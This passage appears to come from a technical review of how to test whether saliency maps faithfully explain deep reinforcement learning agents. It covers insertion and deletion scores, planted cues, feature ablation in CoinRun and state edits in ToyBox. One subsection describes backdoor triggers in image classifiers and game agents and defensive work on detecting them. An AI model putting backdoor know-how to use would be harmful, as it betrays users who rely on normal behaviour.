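The other games only partly fit this pattern. When black replaced the pixels, patch occlusion clearly scored highest on Frostbite's Q-values (5.65, against 0.51 for random maps), but LIME was slightly ahead in Space Invaders and far ahead in Breakout. SARFA scored highest on the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME scored 0.71 and SARFA 0.53. When noise replaced the pixels, random maps scored higher on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders than every method did with its original settings.

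The scores also need careful interpretation. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, the value of the real screen, so an average of 3.08 means that the network often gave partly uncovered Pac-Man screens a much higher value than the complete one. This can happen when objects that raise the Q-value are revealed before those that lower it. The test therefore favours signed maps, which distinguish between the two. Blur saliency squares its changes, so it can rank a dangerous ghost as highly as a pellet, and revealing the ghost early lowers the curve. Partly uncovered screens are also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so some of the high values may simply be errors on unfamiliar input.

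### Is the test circular?

A method that covers pixels in black scores best on a test that does the same, so the test may measure little more than whether both replace pixels with the same colour. Gradient-based methods, which don't cover any pixels, would then start at a disadvantage.

Despite this objection, the result was not guaranteed. Patch occlusion measures each small patch with the rest of the screen intact, while insertion measures growing groups of pixels with most of the screen missing. In the network where either pixel is enough, covering one pixel at a time produces a blank map, which gives the insertion test no order in which to reveal the pixels. Black occlusion's score of 3.08 therefore shows that the effects of single patches predict the effects of larger groups fairly well, at least when the replacement is black.

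Huber and colleagues also defend the dependence on the replacement, because each replacement tests something different. Covering a Pac-Man object in black, the background colour, tests whether the object's presence matters. Using the same replacement for the map and the test is then appropriate, because both concern the same pixel effect. This defence works well for black in Pac-Man, but it is harder to say what random noise tests about the game.

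The usual remedy is to use several replacements, and Huber and colleagues did this both when tuning the methods and when testing them. But no method worked in every test. RISE came closest, but it scored well below patch occlusion and SARFA when those used a replacement that suited the test. Maps made by blurring were just as sensitive to the test's replacement as maps made with a fixed colour.

### Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in Breakout

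Huber and colleagues did not test gradients, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. Helmboldt (2022) ran a deletion test on two of these three methods in a master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The test used two double DQN agents that played Breakout, a weak one that scored 38 points and a strong one that scored 380.

Helmboldt measured the score over a whole game instead of the network's output. At every step, the software computed a saliency map of the real screen, blacked out the top-ranked pixels and let the agent act on the result. The test therefore measures an effect on behaviour, although it changes pixels rather than the game itself. The table shows the share of pixels that had to be blacked out before the score first fell to 5% of normal. Helmboldt tested shares of up to 10%.

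| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| LIME (Quickshift regions) | Never | 1.4% |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb regions) | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Never | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Never | Never |

Plain gradients did better than their noisy appearance suggests. They mostly removed the ball, though not in every frame, and a few pixels of the lower bricks. For the strong agent, Grad-CAM removed large patches near the ball and paddle, as expected from its coarse grid, and for the weak agent it removed only the top rows of the screen. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a finer gradient map, needed 1.6% and 2.4%. Helmboldt says these maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps but are less accurate.

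SmoothGrad's failure is partly due to the test. SmoothGrad ranked many pixels of empty background highly, and painting a black pixel black changes nothing. The derivative at such a pixel describes the effect of brightening it, which this test cannot check. Helmboldt blames the added noise, which puts bright specks in an area where normally only the ball appears, so the network may react to them as it would to a ball. If so, SmoothGrad correctly describes the network's behaviour on noisy screens, but we can learn little about ordinary play from those screens.

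Deleting the pixels that RISE and LIME ranked highest removed patches of bricks but left the ball and paddle visible, and the strong agent still lost nearly all its points. This result is more surprising, because a human player would hardly notice the missing bricks. Gradients and RISE highlighted different parts of the screen, and removing either part ruined the agent's play. A deletion test can confirm that both parts matter, but a low percentage does not show that a map includes everything the agent uses.

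The ranking is fragile. Helmboldt played only one game for each method and percentage, and the weak agent's score sometimes doubled after a deletion. Because the table uses the first percentage at which the score reaches the threshold, a single bad game can make a method look good. Relevance propagation reached the threshold at 0.3% for the weak agent, but the score rose as high as 35% of normal at later percentages. For the strong agent, the score stayed near zero, which is much stronger evidence. Helmboldt also didn't test random maps as a control, so it is unclear how much flickering black pixels lower the score wherever they appear.

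### Reconstructing actions, and the one test of Integrated Gradients

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps by trying to recover the agent's action from them. They made a map for every possible action and assigned each object to the action for which it scored highest. They counted the objects within a certain distance of the agent and predicted the action with the most objects assigned to it. If five pellets near Pac-Man score highest for "go west" and two for "go north", the prediction is "go west". The "agreement" is the share of screens on which the prediction matches the agent's real choice.

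They compared gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SARFA. Theirs is the only study of agents in this section that tested Integrated Gradients. Their DQN played a simplified Pac-Man on a 20-by-11 grid. Its input was lists of zeros and ones that gave the position of each kind of object, rather than images. They also tested the A3C agents trained by Greydanus and colleagues on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout.

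Occlusion gave the highest agreement in most cases, and the three derivative-based methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) did not beat it. In one grid-game example, occlusion and SARFA assigned all the western pellets to the move "go west", whereas the derivative-based methods assigned some pellets to moves that could not reach them.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the derivative methods perform poorly because these methods evaluate the network on meaningless inputs. The baseline for Integrated Gradients was all zeros. A zero in a single cell makes sense because it means that an object is absent, but an entire grid of zeros has no walls, ghosts or Pac-Man. The path from that baseline to the real state also passes through inputs with fractions of objects, which never appeared in the DQN's training.

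Agreement measures faithfulness only indirectly. Counting objects ignores the size of their scores and cannot capture combinations of objects, which might be why an agent chooses a move. Chen and colleagues covered everything at a given distance from Pac-Man and found that covering distant objects rarely changed the agent's action, yet some maps gave such objects very high scores. This is direct evidence that those maps did not match the decision effect. The distance limit excludes distant objects from the count, so overrating them does not lower a map's agreement. In the Atari games, occlusion also had the advantage of covering whole objects, which the software located by template matching.

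### Masks trained to pass

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, which trains a second network to produce saliency maps instead of computing them by a fixed formula. This network reads the screen and outputs a mask for every action. During training, the agent receives only what the chosen action's mask lets through, with the rest replaced by background, and the mask network learns to make the agent pick that action. It also learns to make the agent favor no action when it receives only the hidden part, and a penalty keeps the masks small.

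In the version published at the IJCAI conference in 2025, Zuo and colleagues tested PPO agents in four games and DQNs in the shooting game VizDoom and a driving simulator. They compared VisionMask with LIME, RISE, blur saliency, SARFA and Explainer, an earlier learned mask, but with no method based on gradients. The scores are areas under curves of the chosen action's probability, in per cent:

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man (PPO), insertion | Ms. Pac-Man (PPO), deletion | VizDoom (DQN), insertion | VizDoom (DQN), deletion |
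|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 62.8 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| Explainer | 59.2 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| RISE | 45.7 | 26.2 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| SARFA | 15.6 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| Blur saliency | 14.2 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

VisionMask's advantage is large for the PPO agent but small for the DQN. In the driving simulator, also with a DQN, it scored almost the same as SARFA on insertion (25.8 against 25.6). The two tests conflict on a real agent in Ms. Pac-Man, where SARFA came second on deletion but second to last on insertion.

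The circularity objection is stronger for VisionMask than for patch occlusion, because VisionMask learns to preserve the agent's action when only the highlighted pixels are visible, and insertion measures nearly the same thing. The scores again depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros., using black instead of background lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7, which is worse, and the deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8, which is better. A trained mask might also score well by finding patterns that push the agent towards an action, even if the agent didn't rely on them when it saw the full screen.

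Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a mask network directly on the area under the insertion and deletion curves. At each training step, the software picks a random number k, reveals the k top-ranked pixels and rewards the mask network if the explained network's output stays close to its original output. Averaged over many values of k, this reward is the insertion score. Their method, Ra-NEM, explains image classifiers, and nobody has yet reported using it on a game-playing agent.

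Across four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. But on VGG16, an older network, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, even though it was trained for this score.

Møller and colleagues prove that insertion and deletion are equivalent if both use the same replacement, but their formula for deletion removes the least important pixels first, which is insertion in reverse. When deletion removes the most important pixels first, as in the toy example above, the two tests can give opposite results.

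They respond to the charge of circularity by saying that Ra-NEM also does well on other measures. Its maps change almost completely when the classifier's weights are scrambled, with an average rank correlation of 0.051. But Ra-NEM computes its maps from the classifier's internal activations, so scrambling the weights also changes the mask network's input. The maps would change even if the originals were unfaithful.

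They also repeated the comparison on one classifier with noise, black and blur as the replacements. The scores varied, but Ra-NEM came first each time (0.429, 0.466 and 0.261, against 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198 for RISE). This ranking is more stable than those Huber and colleagues found for DQNs. But Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements, so a test with a new one would be more convincing.

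## Tests in which the experimenter sets the cause: planted cues and edited networks

Insertion and deletion tests have no correct map to compare with, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels the agent uses. An experimenter can fix this by planting a cue:

1. Add a mark to the screen that gives away the right action, and train the agent with it.
2. Change only the mark, and check that the agent's action changes with it.
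3. Compute the saliency map and see whether it highlights the mark.

It also helps to train a control agent with a mark that carries no information. If the map highlights the mark for both agents, the method is probably responding to how the mark looks.

### Hint pixels

The two Breakout agents that Greydanus and colleagues showed to students came from an experiment of this kind, which also covered Pong and Space Invaders. The hints at the top of the screen had one position for each action, and only the position for the expert agent's choice was lit. Control agents saw random values there instead. Both groups learned by imitation, predicting the expert's choice from the screen. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level.

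The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but in all three games blur saliency highlighted the hints only for the agents that had learned from real hints. The method was therefore not simply responding to bright pixels.

The experiment lacks the second step, as Greydanus and colleagues report no test in which they changed or removed the hints during play. The agents almost certainly used the hints, which revealed nearly everything they had to predict, but we don't know whether they used anything else. In some frames the maps also highlighted the ball. The network may have used the ball too, or the map may have highlighted it even though it had no effect on the choice. Lighting the hint for "left" when "right" is the correct response to the ball would help to settle this, because an agent that relies only on hints would go left.

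Blur saliency also had an easy task. It measures a pixel effect, so it will find a lit pixel that the agent depends on, provided the blur smears the pixel enough and nothing else on the screen carries the same information. A gradient map could miss such a pixel if the network's output had levelled off, but Greydanus and colleagues used the planted hints to test only their own method. Even for blur saliency, three successes in three games are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

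### A planted cue can have little effect

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) uses a different cue, the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a network that learns from recorded games can predict many of their moves by copying the cue. When it plays by itself, it may keep repeating its own last move. Networks trained with this cue did significantly worse on all five tasks, three of which were Atari games.

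Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, repeated the experiment with recordings of people playing 15 Atari games. The table shows average scores for ordinary imitation in four of them:

| Game | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 64% |
| Q*bert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 58% |
| Seaquest | 506.3 | 405.8 | 20% |
| Freeway | 22.43 | 22.14 | 1% |

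The same cue ruined play in Demon Attack and made almost no difference in Freeway. A saliency map that ignored the cue in Freeway might well be correct, so an experimenter who skips the second step could reject a faithful method. The scores are only indirect evidence of what each network uses, because they compare networks trained separately. Changing the cue on individual frames would measure its effect on one network directly.

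*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) adds maps to this design. Its networks imitated recorded games of a DQN, with the previous action printed as a white number in the lower left corner. The maps show the average absolute activation in the last convolutional layer. Unlike Grad-CAM, they don't use the gradient of the output, so they can highlight features that later layers ignore.

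In the racing game Enduro, the ordinary network's map covered a small area around the car and the scoreboard but missed the approaching cars. A second network was trained with random objects hidden so that it could not depend on any one of them. Its map included the approaching cars, and it scored 522.8, against 241.4 for the first network. The maps therefore pointed to a real weakness in the first network, but the paper's description of them does not mention the printed number, which a test with a planted cue should look for.

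### Hidden triggers

Security researchers plant cues to study backdoors. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a pattern called the trigger appears in its input. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Grad-CAM located triggers in image classifiers when applied to the attacker's target label. A user who doesn't suspect an attack would have no particular reason to apply it to that label.

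In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the derivatives behind gradient maps to detect game-playing agents with backdoors, including agents with unfamiliar network designs in unfamiliar environments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) illustrates the idea with two agents near a pool of lava. The normal agent's map has negative values that count against moving into the lava, and the backdoored agent's map has none.

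This is good evidence that gradient maps contain information about tampering. It does not show that they can locate a trigger, because the detector looks for a distorted response to ordinary screens, which contain no trigger.

Triggers can also be much subtler than a row of lit pixels. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, studied triggers that blend into ordinary scenes of Breakout. They found that the agent's hidden activations still changed distinctly when a trigger appeared, and used this to detect triggers. They did not test saliency maps, but their agents would be a harder test of those maps than hint pixels are.

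### Scoreboards and backgrounds

Some games already contain misleading cues. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. Blur saliency highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. Both change steadily as the character advances, so they indicate progress on a familiar level but help little on a new one.

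Song and colleagues followed up the map with two interventions. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Training agents with the scoreboard blacked out raised their average score on the new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one, where the standard deviation between runs was 40.

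These results make the map's explanation plausible. But both interventions required training new agents, so they show what an agent can learn from the scoreboard and how the scoreboard affects learning. To check the map itself, Song and colleagues would have had to change the timer shown to the agent the map was computed for.

Their artificial tasks offer a more exact check. Each observation contains the state of the task twice, once in 100 numbers that encode it in the same way on every level, and once in 1,000 numbers whose encoding changes between levels. On a single training level, a linear agent can use either part or any mixture:

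action = α × (answer from the fixed part) + (1 − α) × (answer from the changing part)

Every value of α produces the same actions on that level, but only an agent with α = 1 is sure to act correctly on other levels. The derivatives of the action are the agent's weights, so a gradient map reveals α exactly. An experimenter could use the same design to test maps of nonlinear networks, where the correct answer is less obvious.

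In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) made blur saliency maps of a strong actor-critic agent and concluded that in Pong it watched the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, neither of which they considered necessary for winning. They therefore masked both and trained a modified DQN on recordings of the strong agent's play. The DQN averaged 21.0 points without seeing the masked areas, compared with 20.8 for the original agent with the full screen.

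This shows that an agent can win without the masked areas, but Li and colleagues report no test of the original agent on masked screens, so we don't know whether that agent used them. Their map of the new DQN highlights the ball and the DQN's own paddle. It could hardly have highlighted the opponent, because blurring the inside of a uniform mask changes nothing.

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares saliency maps of several agents trained with irrelevant backgrounds. Its own agent's maps stay mostly on the important objects, while other agents seem to keep some dependence on the background. But the paper's agent learns partly by predicting its own saliency maps and using them to mask the screen, so its maps focus on those objects partly because of how it was trained.

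*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simple grid world in which the agent has to pick up a ball of a given colour. A red box stands next to the right ball, stands next to a wrong one, or is absent. SHAP values suggested that a neural network relied heavily on the squares around the target ball. An experimenter can test such a claim by moving the box and observing which ball the agent picks up.

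### Blinding an agent to one kind of object

An experimenter can also intervene inside the network. The most informative example uses a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. The agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. Its state value estimates the discounted probability of reaching the coin.

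The experimenters applied Integrated Gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of to the pixels. Their baseline was zero activation throughout the layer, so the scores add up to the drop in state value when the whole layer is set to zero. A positive score means a feature makes success look more likely.

The layer has 32 channels. The experimenters used non-negative matrix factorisation to condense the channels' scores, collected over a few thousand screens, into eight features, each a weighted mixture of channels. They named each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. One responded to saws, for example, and another to enemies moving left.

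These names are hypotheses about what the network detects. To test them, the experimenters removed one feature at a time. If h is the list of 32 activations at one position and v is the mixture that defines the feature, the next layer receives

h − (v·h / v·v) × v

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. The experimenters made it by changing the weights of the next layer, then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

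| Network and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made fatal collisions with saws about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. Removing the other feature mainly caused collisions with enemies moving left. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies can turn round after the agent has failed to detect them.

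This is much stronger evidence than a sensible-looking map. Each feature's name predicted a specific change in behaviour, and if the name had been wrong, the edit would probably have caused different failures or none. The agent still plays the normal game, so the edits also avoid the problem of unnatural screens, but the later layers may receive unfamiliar combinations of activations.

In the last row of the table, making the saws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points. Removing the saw feature raised it by 12.39 points, 39% as much, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. Repeating the edit raised that 39% to only about 50% before it damaged the agent's other abilities.

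The edits do not test whether Integrated Gradients gives the right score to an individual object on a given screen. In one example, the saw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it. The experimenters suspect that correlations between objects cause such oddities. If coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network could raise its estimate by 1% for each, or by 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. Both add up to 2%, so the difference would show only if the two objects appeared separately.

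The experiment also does not show that Integrated Gradients was necessary. The experimenters might have found the same channels from the activations alone, and they did not compare other saliency methods in the editing test. The scores explained the state value, but the failures depended on the agent's actions. The value and action outputs both use the edited layer, so an edit can change the actions even if the map explains only the value.

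The technique may work less well for a DQN that plays Atari games, because most of these games offer far less variety than randomly generated levels. CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, and many of their features responded to irrelevant background objects. Two of the researchers judged 4% to 53% of these agents' features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen.

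### A reference value for every pixel

A planted cue normally tests only whether a map highlights roughly the right place. A recent protocol for image classifiers also checks the scores of individual pixels. It adds a small artificial pattern to the training images while keeping their original content, then verifies that the classifier mainly uses the pattern. It estimates each pixel's Shapley value and treats these values as the correct map. Across several datasets and network designs, existing saliency methods often gave individual pixels inaccurate scores. Nobody has yet reported such a test on a game-playing agent.

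An experimenter could calculate exact Shapley values for a DQN if the planted cue were small. The cue could be a square of 4 by 4 pixels that indicates the right action and appears in all four frames, with each pixel position treated as one feature across the frames. The 16 features have 65,536 subsets, and evaluating them all would take less than two minutes per screen at the speed Huber and colleagues measured for their DQNs.

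But a test that uses Shapley values as the reference would mark single-pixel occlusion as wrong for both of the earlier two-pixel networks that score 5 and 5, even though occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing each pixel. Reporting the effects of changing single pixels and groups of pixels alongside the Shapley values would be better.

### From simple cues to natural strategies

Most planted cues are small, stay in one place and are enough on their own to determine the answer. Natural strategies rarely depend on such simple cues. To return a ball in Breakout, an agent has to combine the paddle's position with the ball's position and motion over several frames. A method that finds a lit pixel in a corner may still miss this combination. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests saliency methods in fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that these may seem primitive next to real data,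 but defends them as a way to examine methods before people rely on them.

That defence is reasonable for failures. A method that misses a dominant cue in plain sight, after an intervention has confirmed that the agent uses it, is unlikely to do better with a subtle strategy. Success tells us less, but experimenters can make the cues harder:

- **Redundant:** show the same hint in two corners. Blur saliency covers one area at a time, so it may miss both.
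- **Relational:** let two marks of the same colour mean "left" and two different colours mean "right". Neither mark means anything without the other.
- **Moving:** attach the hint to the ball, so that the map has to separate the hint from the object that carries it.
- **Unreliable:** make the hint correct only 80% of the time, so that the agent has a reason to use the rest of the screen too.

In each of these tests, the experimenter can still change the cue and measure the effect. Experimenters have also moved further from planted marks, by using rewards to set an agent's preferences in a custom version of Pong or by studying emulators whose workings are fully known.

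## Tests that change the state of the game and draw the screen again

Experimenters can also test saliency maps without planting a mark, using strategies that an agent has learned from the game itself. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of a game, let the game draw the new screen, and computed the saliency map again. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million iterations and made gradient maps (which they called "Jacobian saliency"), blur saliency maps and object saliency maps. They did not test Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or DQN agents.

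### What researchers had concluded from maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and collected 46 claims from them. In every claim, the researchers interpreted the highlighted areas as the agent's focus. In 40 claims (87%), they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, but they ran any further experiment for only three of the 46 (7%).

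| Type of map | Claims | Offer an explanation | Backed by a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments, both on deep Q-networks. Their maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so they added a pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the formation. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

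The percentages depend partly on one paper, by Yang and colleagues, which contains 17 of the 46 claims and no experiment. Only two of the 11 papers include an experiment, so the share is also low when counted by paper.

Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are impossible to refute, such as Zahavy and colleagues' statement that a DQN playing Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This claim seems testable but vague. An experimenter could replace the diver with an enemy in the same place and see whether the Q-values stay about the same. But Zahavy and colleagues did not define "misunderstood" in terms of a test like this, so a reader can't tell which result would count against the claim.

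### Turning a map into a testable claim

To avoid this problem, Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims link a salient concept to a learned representation, and that representation to behaviour. The experimenter then knows what to change and what to measure. For the Breakout claim, Atrey and colleagues move the tunnel. They expect it to stay about equally salient, because it is still a tunnel and the network's weights do not change after training.

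They edited game states in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games. ToyBox also gives the position of every object, so they could average the saliency over a box around each object instead of judging it by eye.

ToyBox only imitates the original games, whose source code is not available. In a second paper, *Toybox* (2019), Tosch, Clary and colleagues checked the imitation by training agents with three algorithms, including A2C and PPO, using ten random seeds for each. On Breakout and Amidar, the agents reached similar scores and roughly the same ranking in ToyBox as in the originals. They could not compare Space Invaders, the third game in ToyBox, this way because their version has only the first level.

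### The gap in the Breakout wall

Atrey and colleagues first tested the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. They took a screen with a strongly highlighted gap and shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. The gap became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right.

The paddle was on the right of the screen, so the agent may have been responding to a gap near the paddle. To test this, Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. In other versions, they mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlight did not follow the gap in any of these versions. They conclude that neither the presence of a gap nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains the original highlight, and that the location on the screen matters.

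This is the least precise of their three tests. It started from one screen, and they present the result as pictures, without a measure of how much the salience changed. They also do not say how they treated the older frames in the agent's input. If they changed only the newest frame, the wall would appear to have jumped sideways, and the agent might have responded to the jump.

### The score display in Amidar

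In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps almost always highlighted the player, as expected, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent had learned that a rising score goes with higher reward, or whether it used the score to track its place on a memorised route, which is possible because the game always unfolds in the same way. They hypothesised that the agent used the score to guide it through the maze.

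They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the score's saliency for 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 runs. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, and some did more harm than others. The score's saliency stayed close to its original course.

They then calculated how far the reward and the saliency departed from an unaltered game at each time step, and correlated the two. If saliency indicated how much the agent's play depended on the score, larger departures in one should go with larger departures in the other. The table shows the correlations that Atrey and colleagues found for each type of map:

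| Displayed score | Object | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All of these correlations are weak. Even the highest, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, whereas the accumulated reward barely changes from one step to the next. Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero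 after a death and kept the last reward, which could produce some correlation by itself.

They conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because play differed greatly even when the maps were similar. That is correct, but the maps can still be accurate. Suppose an agent has memorised its route by the score. It prefers "right" to "left" by 3 when the display shows 40, prefers "left" by 3 when it shows 41, and has no preference when the display is covered. Covering the score changes the preference by 3 in both cases, so the score is equally salient. But if the experimenter displays 41 when the agent should see 40, the agent turns the wrong way and may die. The map accurately shows the effect of covering the score, which is a different intervention from displaying the wrong number.

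The experiment provides some support for the maps, because they marked the score as important and changing the score harmed the agent's play. To support them fully, an experimenter would also have to change something they barely highlight and find that it does less harm.

### The distance of enemies in Amidar

The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

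Atrey and colleagues first checked whether the pattern was real. For 1,000 frames of play, they recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Then they intervened, moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away and computing the saliency again. The table shows the correlations between distance and saliency, which should be negative if nearby enemies are more salient:

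| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For the object maps, the apparent pattern was mostly not real. Only enemy 4 shows it clearly in ordinary play, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. The correlation of −0.298 given for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since the p-value beside it is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value close to zero.

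In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close during ordinary play, so a viewer who noticed this pattern was right. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four and weakened for the fifth. Some third factor, such as the stage of the game or the part of the maze, probably influenced both distance and saliency in ordinary play. The paper's summary that there is no correlation fits the object maps better than the blur maps.

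For the gradient maps, the appendix lists a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly zero for every moved enemy. An ordinary regression would not give a p-value of zero with a correlation of zero. Most likely the saliency did not vary in these cases, or there was nothing to analyse. Atrey and colleagues took the zeros to show that distance has no effect.

The test could also have missed some effects. Judging by the p-values, enemies 2 to 5 were moved only about 110 to 160 times each, which is too few to detect a weak relationship. The test measured distance as horizontal plus vertical distance, so an enemy behind a wall may count as close even when the route to it is long. Correlation also measures a steady trend, so it might miss an effect if the agent reacts only to enemies a few steps away.

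### When a changed map is still right

These tests assume that an agent should treat equivalent situations alike. A network's design doesn't guarantee this for the Breakout wall, because the fully connected layers can learn to respond to a gap on the right and ignore one on the left. Training encourages the network to treat both gaps alike only if both appear often and treating them alike earns more reward.

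Foley and colleagues' tunnel test on two PPO agents suggests that agents learn such one-sided habits. An agent that exploits tunnels should quickly hit the last brick of any nearly finished tunnel. Instead, the median time over 30 trials ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. Whatever the wall looked like, the agent trained for 10 million steps kept hitting the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million kept hitting it to the centre column.

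If an agent only ever sends the ball to the right, a map that highlights a gap on the right and not its mirror image is accurate. Judging a map therefore requires knowing what the agent does as well as where the highlight goes:

| | Agent aims at the moved gap | Agent does not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight follows the gap | Supports the viewer's conclusion | The viewer is wrong, though the gap may still affect the output |
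| Highlight does not follow the gap | The map misses the gap, or the agent locates it from other pixels | The viewer is wrong, and the map may be faithful |

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured only the saliency map's highlight, so their result belongs somewhere in the bottom row. The PPO agents' habits suggest the right-hand cell, but Atrey and colleagues tested different agents, trained with another algorithm.

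Tests on Amidar give similar evidence. The enemies in ToyBox's standard version follow fixed loops, so an agent can avoid them by memorising a route. Tosch and colleagues took an A2C agent trained on these loops and tested it with three other enemy movements, including chasing the player on sight. They also disabled the jump that lets the player escape over an enemy. The agent still did about as well as before against the familiar loops but died quickly against all the other movements. They infer that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. A saliency map in which an enemy's distance from the player makes no difference to its salience would be correct for such an agent. The enemies might still be somewhat salient, because their positions on a fixed loop show how far the game has progressed.

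Atrey and colleagues' tests are therefore strong evidence against the conclusions people draw from maps, but much weaker evidence that the maps misstate the effects of pixels. Object saliency can hardly misstate them, because it directly measures the effect of covering an object. A gradient map could, but testing this would require editing one object at a time in the game's state, recording how much the action preferences change on the next screen, and checking whether the map ranks the objects in the same order as those changes. ToyBox makes this test possible, but Atrey and colleagues instead compared saliency with reward over long stretches of play or with distance.

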